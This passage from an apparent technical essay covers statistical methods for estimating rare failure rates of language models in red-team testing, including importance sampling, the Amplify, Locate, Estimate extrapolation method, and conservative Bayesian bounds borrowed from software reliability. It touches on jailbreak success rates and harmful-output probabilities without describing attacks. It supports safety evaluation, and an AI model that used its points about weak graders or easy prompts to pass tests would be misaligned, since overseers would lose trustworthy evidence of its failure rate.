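In the paper's own checks, the beta distribution fitted adequately in nine of 12 settings. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the model to other data and had to add a group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero, because the rates had two peaks. The fitting method also matters. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier method, which sorts rates into bins, gives estimates that are consistently too low.

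Singh and Singh also give an interval that assumes nothing about the distribution of rates. If the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of survivors after m attempts runs from L to U, the share after N attempts lies between L^(N/m) and U, with at least the same confidence. With 42 survivors among 159 requests, L is 19.7% and U is 34.0%, so the attacks' success rate after 1,000 attempts lies between 66% and practically 100%. Singh and Singh describe this interval as deliberately conservative, since it ignores everything except the number of survivors. Even so, much of the difference between its width of 34 percentage points and the beta model's width of about three comes from the beta assumption.

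### Reweighting failures from an altered model

Importance sampling makes failures more common by drawing outputs from a different model and then correcting for the change. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, q(y) the probability that the altered model does, and h(y) equal 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

θ = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y).

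The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's outputs. An evaluator can therefore sample n outputs from it, give each failure the weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y), and estimate θ by the total weight of the failures divided by n. This estimate is correct on average, provided the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. Its variance is

(1/n) [Σ p(y)² h(y)/q(y) − θ²].

The variance would be zero if q were proportional to p(y)h(y), because every sample would then be a failure with weight θ, but building such a model requires already knowing θ. The variance becomes very large when the altered model rarely produces a failure that the original produces relatively often, because the weight p(y)/q(y) is then large.

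Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 outputs, with one tenth of the failures taking form A and the rest form B. The altered model produces form A in half of its outputs but form B only once in a million. Each A failure has a weight of 0.00002, and each B failure has a weight of 90. In a sample of 500, the evaluator will almost certainly see about 250 A failures and no B failures, and will estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The usual 95% interval extends only about 9% either side of that estimate, although the true rate is ten times higher. About one sample in 2,000 contains a B failure, which raises the estimated failure rate to 18%. The estimates are correct on average, but their variance is about 80 times that of ordinary sampling from the original model.

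So 250 failures give an accurate posterior for the altered model's failure rate, but they don't guarantee a good estimate of the original rate, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The Beta posterior doesn't apply to the weighted estimate, because the failures no longer count equally. Evaluators often use the bootstrap instead, but it can only resample failures that are in the data.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that long outputs make the problem worse. An output's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences accumulate. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights of 500-token outputs vary so much that the effective sample size is about 1/150 of the nominal size. For 1,000-token outputs, it is about 1/22,000.

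Importance sampling can still greatly reduce the number of outputs needed when the altered model stays close to the original. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of five open models to make harmful outputs more likely. They blended each altered model with its original to keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, and chose the blend that came closest to the ideal q on a subset of the prompts. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

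The evidence is weaker at the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples would contain only one failure on average. The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for one failure in 10,000 samples is about 220 times the lower end, so agreement with such a count is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. Angell and colleagues also left out prompts whose ordinary samples contained no failures.

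Each of these estimates is for a single prompt, and small changes in wording can change the estimate greatly. For one harmful request to Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% after an ordinary paraphrase. An evaluator would therefore need estimates for many prompts to draw any conclusions about general use, and the number of prompts would again limit precision.

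Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They trained the altered model to produce the rare event while limiting how far it drifted from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, such as whether a particular token appears in the output. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is impressive for events that ordinary testing would never find, but far less precise than a 95% interval based on 128 failures found by ordinary sampling.

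### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adapts subset simulation, a technique that requires scoring the severity of each response. The evaluator finds the score that 10% of responses exceed, generates new cases above that score, finds the score that 10% of those exceed, and so on. The evaluator can then estimate a probability of one in a million as the product of six probabilities of one in ten.

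With 1,000 independent cases at each step, each factor would be estimated from about 100 successes, and the product would have a relative standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling with the same 6,000 cases would produce 0.006 failures on average. The reasoning behind the theorem nearly applies here, since each step is a pass/fail test with plenty of successes. But the cases within a step are not fully independent, because they start from the survivors of the previous step and so resemble one another. If an early step includes no examples of some kind of failure, later steps may never reach it.

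*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also keeps the original model, and reallocates the sampling budget while the model is still writing its responses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines samples biased to several different degrees towards the rare event, and calculates bootstrap intervals for the result. The paper applies this method to unusually hard-to-read output from a small model trained on children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it produced no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

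### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

Safety training provides a direction in which to alter a model. Reichherzer and colleagues use this direction in their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), to measure how often a fine-tuned model still fails. Their running example is a model fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens safely. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the running time can leak information.

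ALE first amplifies the failure. Fine-tuning changes the log-probability of every possible next token. ALE reverses that change and continues past the base model, creating a family of models indexed by an amplification level t. The fine-tuned model is at t = −1, the base model is at t = 0, and failures usually become more common as t rises.

The second step is to choose the level t at which to measure. Failures are still rare if t is too low, but if it is too high, nearly every output fails and the failure rate stops responding to t. ALE scans the levels using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, which requires only token probabilities, not a grader. It converts the divergence into a rough stand-in for the failure rate and picks the highest level at which the logarithm of that stand-in still rises linearly. In the running example, this was t = 4.5.

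The third step is to estimate the rate and its slope from one graded batch. At t = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 rollouts, or 12.1%. Let P(t) be the failure rate at level t, which is the sum of pₜ(y) over all failing outputs y. Then

d log P(t)/dt = Σ [pₜ(y)/P(t)] · d log pₜ(y)/dt.

The fraction in brackets is the probability of output y given that the output fails. The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average, over failing outputs, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with t. ALE calculates this average from the token probabilities of the 124 failures. If s is the resulting slope, the estimate for another level is

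P̂(t) = 0.121 × exp((t − 4.5)s).

The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units below the measured level. With a slope of 1.7, for example, its estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−9.35), or about 1 in 95,000.

An earlier method measures the failure rate at several amplification levels and fits a straight line through the logarithms of those rates. It needs no formula for the slope, but it uses many of its graded rollouts at levels where failures are less common. For example, 256 rollouts at t = 3 would yield only two or three failures if the slope were 1.7. Reichherzer and colleagues compared the methods on 32 targets with 1,024 graded rollouts each. The typical error was a factor of 2.11 for a line through four levels and 1.35 for ALE.

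Across 41 targets with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 of ALE's estimates came within a factor of three of direct counts. Twenty-nine of the targets were short code expressions and 12 were complete functions from a security benchmark. The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, which can fail under different conditions from ALE's. The table shows four of the 12 functions, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is an exact match. The third column gives the share of the target's failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

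| Task | Counted failure rate | Failures also seen when amplified | Extrapolation ÷ count | Reweighting ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later checkpoint | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File parsing, later checkpoint | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, earlier checkpoint | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key size, earlier checkpoint | 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting was accurate when amplification reproduced the target's failures. In the two cases where amplification mostly did not reproduce them, the estimates were off by factors of 24 and 77. Extrapolation can do better in such cases because it uses the failures only to measure a trend. But an evaluator cannot fill in the third column without running the large direct test that the method is meant to replace.

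In the file-parsing task, all eight failures in the direct count used a safe method of reading the file but mishandled an error message. The benchmark's automatic test flagged them, although they did not demonstrate the vulnerability it was meant to detect. Amplification cannot correct a grader's mistakes, so the rate measured here was that of failing the test.

### Sampling error and extrapolation error

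Reichherzer and colleagues give a bound that separates the sources of error in an extrapolated rate. Let P\* and s be the true failure rate and slope at the measured level, P̂\* and ŝ their estimates, and Δ the distance to the target. If the second derivative of the log failure rate never exceeds C in size along the way, then

|log(θ̂/θ)| ≤ |log(P̂\*/P\*)| + Δ|ŝ − s| + CΔ²/2.

The normal approximation from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem is accurate for the error in the amplified rate, log(P̂\*/P\*). With 124 failures in 1,024 rollouts and a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for P\* is 10.3% to 14.3%. The approximation gives 10.1% to 14.1%, and the prior has little influence.

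Uncertainty about the slope is larger, because the extrapolation multiplies it by 5.5. If the failures' individual slopes have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 124 has a standard error of 0.09, which becomes 0.49 at the target. The 95% interval for the failure rate then extends by a factor of about 2.6 in each direction. This error is also nearly normal on a logarithmic scale, and it shrinks as the number of failures grows.

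The bending term, CΔ²/2, does not depend on sample size, so a hundred times as many rollouts would make the two sampling errors ten times smaller but leave this one unchanged. If the slope falls steadily from 1.7 at the measured level to about 1.4 at the fine-tuned model, the second derivative is 0.05 and the true rate is about twice the estimate. Even a narrow posterior for the amplified rate therefore omits an error that may be larger than the posterior's whole width. For five of the 12 functions in ALE's results, the 95% sampling interval for the ratio of ALE's estimate to the direct count excluded 1, which is direct evidence of error that the sampling interval omits.

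Amplifying further to collect more failures can make the estimate worse. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the measured level up by one unit, only 6 of 35 estimates came within a factor of three, because the log failure rate bends as it approaches its maximum. In another case, the amplified model failed in 698 of 1,024 rollouts. That is an excellent sample by the theorem's standards, but extrapolation would have overestimated the two target rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the rollouts fail, a rule its designers added after seeing this case.

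A Bayesian can include the extrapolation error by treating it as another unknown with its own prior. Data from the amplified model provide almost no information about the curve below the range they cover, so the posterior for this error stays close to the prior however many rollouts the evaluator adds. As with a test that finds no failures, the width of the interval then depends on the assumed prior.

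That prior could come from cases in which someone has counted the true rate. If about 90% of ALE's estimates are within a factor of three of the true rate, as in the 41 comparisons, and the estimates are too high as often as too low, then three times the estimate is roughly a 95% upper bound. For an estimate of 1 in 95,000, the bound would be about 1 in 32,000. By the rule of three, a direct test would need about 95,000 attempts without a failure to establish the same bound. But all 41 comparisons involve versions of one small model writing short pieces of code, and some share the same batch of rollouts. An evaluator who applies the factor of three to a different model or kind of failure assumes that the errors will be similar.

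## Bayesian bounds that do not rely on large samples

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not justify a Bayesian bound reported after a test with no failures or after extrapolation from an amplified model. One alternative, for evaluators willing to use a uniform prior, is to rely on the exact coverage of the resulting upper bound. Evaluators who know more about the model, or want to make a stronger claim, need a different argument.

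### Coherence

Suppose a person will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the failure rate exceeds 1%, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Buying both costs the person $1.20 and returns $1, whatever the failure rate is. Bruno de Finetti proved that people can avoid such sure losses only if their prices obey the rules of probability. For bets that take effect only if the test finds x failures, the same argument requires people to update by Bayes' rule. Beliefs that meet these requirements are called coherent.

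If an evaluator's prior describes what they believe, and they accept the statistical model, then to be coherent they must be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the 95% upper credible bound. This holds whether the test has 500 attempts, one or none, and whatever the bound's frequentist coverage.

But a regulator may not share the developer's prior. Suppose the developer's prior is Beta(1, 9999), which expects about one failure in 10,000 attempts, and the regulator's is uniform. After 500 clean attempts, the developer's 95% upper bound is 0.029% and the regulator's is 0.60%, about twenty times as high. The developer's bound was already 0.030% before the test, so it comes almost entirely from the prior. Both bounds are coherent, because coherence only requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other, not correct. A developer who relies on this argument should at least publish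 the counts, so that readers can update their own priors.

### Priors chosen for their coverage

One could instead use a matching prior, which is chosen for the coverage it produces, whether or not it reflects anyone's beliefs. In smooth models with continuous data, the coverage of a 95% upper credible bound usually differs from 95% by order 1/√n. Welch and Peers showed in 1963 that the Jeffreys prior reduces this difference to order 1/n when there is one unknown parameter.

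A change of scale shows why. The slope of 2·arcsin(√θ) is 1/√(θ(1−θ)), the square root of the Fisher information, so on this scale an attempt gives the same information at every failure rate. Estimates therefore scatter by about the same amount wherever the true value lies. If the prior is flat on this scale, the posterior around the estimate approximately mirrors the scatter of estimates around the true value, so a bound with 5% of the posterior above it falls below the true value in about 5% of tests. This flat prior is the Jeffreys prior for θ.

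This result is limited because failure counts are whole numbers, which makes coverage jump. If U(x) is the upper bound on the expected failures λ after x failures, coverage drops by the probability of observing x failures as the true λ rises past U(x). For large λ the drop is about 0.1/√λ, which is larger than the error of order 1/λ that matching would otherwise give. Near 63 expected failures, the coverage of the 95% Jeffreys bound falls from 95.7% to 94.3% as λ passes U(50). The drops are much larger when there are few failures. For any prior, coverage is 100% when λ is below U(0) and 1 − e^(−U(0)) just above it, so changing the prior moves the drop but cannot remove it.

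A credible bound's coverage matches its stated probability much more closely if the test runs until the first failure and the data are the number of attempts, N. The Fisher information of this test is 1/(θ²(1−θ)), so the matching prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1−θ)), and the 95% upper bound is about 3.0/N. When failures are rare, N has thousands of likely values, so it is nearly continuous. The bound then has almost exactly 95% coverage, even though each test contains only one failure.

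One objection to matching priors is that they change with the stopping rule. The two laboratories each observed 499 passes and then a failure, but the 95% bound is 0.78% for the one that fixed its number of attempts in advance and 0.60% for the one that stopped at its first failure. An evaluator who uses matching priors therefore gives up the principle that the posterior depends only on the record of attempts.

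The matching prior also depends on which quantity the evaluator wants to bound. Suppose a test divides its attempts equally among ten kinds of attack and finds no failures. Separate Jeffreys priors on the ten rates give an upper bound of 9.2 on the total expected failures, while one Jeffreys prior on the overall rate gives 1.9. *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) says that matching priors are useful for constructing frequentist procedures, but that many Bayesians worry about their focus on particular parameters.

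### What testing alone cannot establish

Neither argument lets a developer claim a failure rate far below 1/n without strong prior beliefs. Engineers faced the same difficulty with aircraft software. An often-quoted requirement for airliner systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much testing could support a claim that software met this requirement.

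They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, and gave that rate a Gamma prior with parameters a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

With a = 1, this equals one half when t = b + t₀. An observer with no prior information (b = 0) needs a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, for an even chance of another billion. An observer who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of running the next million hours without failure must set b to 999,000, which means practically believing the claim before the test starts.

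In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion using frequentist methods. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the average time to the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies running together.

Their argument is weaker for systems that can be tested much faster than they run in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month in use, but can be tested on one every tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Language models can be tested quickly too. By the rule of three, bounding a failure rate at one in a billion attempts takes about 3 billion attempts without a failure, which 1,000 copies answering once a second would finish in 35 days. But a grader that wrongly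 flagged one harmless output in a million would raise about 3,000 false alarms. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the debate, similarly argues that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so what a test could prove was now limited by doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, the software counterpart of a grader.

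Fixing each failure as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives data from a command-and-control program that was debugged this way. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so later fixes remove rarer ones and improve the system less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Red-teamers who patch each jailbreak they find will probably see the same diminishing returns.

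A development process's good track record is also limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, a uniform prior on the process's success rate gives the eleventh a 92% chance of doing so. That is encouraging, but it falls far short of near-certainty that the product has a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

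In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the position of Littlewood and Strigini, who deny having set a fixed numerical limit and hold that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

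### The worst prior consistent with what the assessor knows

If the claim needs strong prior beliefs, the assessor has to justify them, and evidence rarely supports a complete prior distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only part of a prior, such as a probability φ that θ is at most ε. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

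Suppose the test finds no failures in n attempts and the claim is that θ is at most b, where b is larger than ε. Let A be the integral of (1−θ)ⁿ with respect to the prior over θ ≤ b, and let B be the same integral over θ > b. The posterior confidence in the claim is A/(A+B), so the worst prior makes A small and B large.

The probability φ must lie at or below ε, and (1−θ)ⁿ is smallest there at θ = ε. The remaining 1−φ may lie anywhere above ε. Any of it at or below b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above b, and as close to b as possible, where a clean test is most likely. The assessor's confidence is therefore at least

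φ(1−ε)ⁿ / [φ(1−ε)ⁿ + (1−φ)(1−b)ⁿ].

For example, take φ = 0.5, ε = 0.00001 and b = 0.001. The assessor thinks there is an even chance that the model fails at most once in 100,000 attempts, and wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. The odds in favour of the claim start at 1 and have to reach 19, so

n = ln 19 / ln(0.99999/0.999) ≈ 2,970.

The table varies φ and keeps ε and b the same.

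| Prior | Confidence after 500 clean attempts | Clean attempts for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only φ = 0.1 stated | 15% | 5,191 |
| Only φ = 0.5 stated | 62% | 2,973 |
| Only φ = 0.9 stated | 94% | 755 |
| Uniform | 39% | 2,994 |

The argument needs the model premise and a defensible φ, but not a large sample. It also partly answers the objection to coherence. The developer and the regulator need not agree on a whole prior, because the result holds for anyone who assigns a probability of at least φ to θ ≤ ε.

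The method shows how much a prior curve chosen for convenience can reduce the testing required. The steep prior Beta(0.05, 1) puts 56% of its probability on failure rates of at most one in 100,000, and it gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% after only about 270 failure-free attempts. An assessor who can defend the 56% but not the rest of the curve needs about 2,720 failure-free attempts to reach the same bound. The difference of about 2,450 attempts comes from the curve's shape, for which the assessor has no evidence.

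Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers, who average about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

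No amount of clean testing can support a bound below ε, because θ could be exactly ε under the stated belief. Winkler and colleagues discussed an X-ray contrast agent for which one of the two prior judgements was a 95% chance that the reaction rate was below 0.75%. With that judgement alone, the worst-case 95% bound after 167 patients without a reaction is still 0.75%, compared with 0.11% from the fitted Beta prior. Bounds just above ε can also require many clean attempts. In the red-team example with φ = 0.5, a bound of one in 50,000 requires about 294,000, nearly twice as many as with the uniform prior.

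The weak point is the source of φ. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be safe, and at simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional means. A developer might have such evidence for a small program that blocks an agent from sending money. But without a record of comparable models, the developer would find it hard to defend assigning an even chance that a language model's own failure rate is below one in 100,000.

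If the assessor's statement allows θ to be zero, one failure reduces the confidence in any bound to zero, because the worst prior puts probability φ on θ = 0 and a model with that failure rate would never fail. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a positive lower limit on θ. If that limit is one in a million in the red-team example, one failure raises the requirement from 2,973 attempts to about 9,860. With a uniform prior, one failure raises it only to about 4,740.

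They also considered what happens when a maker updates a car after testing it, a problem AI developers share. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is certain the new one is no worse, the new version needs no test miles. An assessor who is 99% sure needs 19 million miles from the new version, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. Small doubts about an update can therefore require as much testing as the original claim did.

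### Pessimistic about which claim?

The worst prior depends on the claim. An operator planning for failures may care about the expected failure rate rather than confidence in a bound. After 2,973 clean attempts, the prior that was worst for the 0.1% bound gives an expected rate of 0.006%, or 60 failures per million uses. But another prior with the same φ and ε gives 0.010%, or 104 per million. It puts the less favourable half of its probability at a rate of about 0.044%, which is low enough to remain plausible after the test and high enough to raise the expected rate.

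The reverse mistake is worse. The second prior puts no probability on values of θ above 0.1%, so an assessor who used it for the original claim would report complete confidence that θ is at most 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one claim to assess another leads to overly optimistic results.

Salako and Muhammad generalize the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (November 2025). They treat every prior that fits the assessor's partial beliefs as a separate inference problem and solve for the worst answer. The assessor may state probabilities for any number of intervals of θ, and the test may include failures. The claim being assessed is that the next m uses will all succeed. Salako and Muhammad stress that conservatism is relative, because the worst prior depends on the claim, the observations,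 the stated beliefs and the statistical model.

In one example, Salako and Muhammad turn the uniform prior into a partial prior by keeping only the probabilities it gives to three intervals, the lowest ending at one in a million. With the full uniform prior, software needs 4,602 failure-free uses before the assessor can be about 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. With the partial prior, the requirement for this claim and two similar ones rises to between about 39,000 and 52,000 uses, depending on where the second interval ends.

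The increase is so large because the uniform prior puts nearly all its probability on high failure rates, which a clean test quickly rules out. When the second interval ends at one in 10,000, the worst prior concentrates that probability at about one in 4,200, a rate that takes a much longer clean test to rule out. If the assessor specified more, narrower intervals, the answer would approach the ordinary uniform-prior result. A very cautious answer may therefore reflect how little the assessor specified rather than how dangerous the system is.

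Salako and Muhammad also compare ways of continuing after a failure. Developers often fix the fault and restart the count. With the uniform prior, if a failure occurred at use 1,000 and the count restarted, developers could approve the system after 5,602 uses in total. If they kept the failure in the record and assumed that the fix changed nothing, they would need 9,229. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that keeping the failure in the record is more conservative than restarting.

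### Doubts about independence

All of these calculations assume independent attempts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that assumption instead of accepting or rejecting it. In their model an attempt fails with probability θ overall, but an attempt that follows a failure fails with probability κ. If κ = θ the attempts are independent, and if κ is higher, failures come in runs. The probability of n clean attempts is

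(1−θ) · [1 − (1−κ)θ/(1−θ)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When κ = 1, every attempt has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of passing all n attempts is 1−θ, whatever n is. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore passes a test of any length 99.9% of the time.

Let δ be the assessor's prior probability that failures come in runs. For the claim that θ is at most b, the worst prior places probability δ on θ just above b, with κ = 1. This adds δ(1−b) to the denominator of the earlier formula and reduces the prior probability of independent failures with θ above b to 1−φ−δ. The table again uses φ = 0.5, ε = 0.00001 and b = 0.001.

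| Clean attempts | Confidence, independence certain | Confidence, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62% | 62% |
| 2,973 | 95% | 93% |
| 8,500 | 99.98% | 98% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 500,000 | Nearly 100% | 25% |

A 1% doubt has little effect at first, but the term it adds does not shrink as the test continues, while even a model with a failure rate of ε becomes less likely to have produced such a long clean run. Confidence therefore peaks and then tends to zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens whenever the assessor states a continuous prior for θ and allows any chance of positive correlation. Doubts about negative correlation, in which failures tend to alternate with passes, have almost no effect.

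Even slight doubt that tests are independent can greatly raise an upper bound on the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers 100,000 failure-free tests with ε at one in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 0.0047%. A prior doubt of 0.35% about independence raises it to 10%.

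A longer clean test can make a system look worse under the worst prior because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below ε. This is open to objection, since after 500,000 clean attempts a reasonable person would conclude that θ is probably well below ε. An assessor who can defend a belief about these lower rates should add it. If the system might be free of faults, so that ε = 0, confidence no longer falls, although in the example it levels off at 98% instead of approaching certainty. This assumption may suit a short program, but not most sampled language models.

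A few isolated failures can help, because they rule out κ = 1. Salako and Zhao find that if the prior doubts about dependence were weak enough, confidence can then approach certainty as further clean attempts accumulate, though this may take a great many. A test with some failures can therefore give more confidence than an equally long test with none.

In red-teaming, a long clean run may also mean that the prompts were too easy or that the grader missed every failure. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to look for separate evidence against such explanations. A red-team evaluator could run the same prompts and grader on a model known to fail, because a test that cannot detect failures would find none there either.
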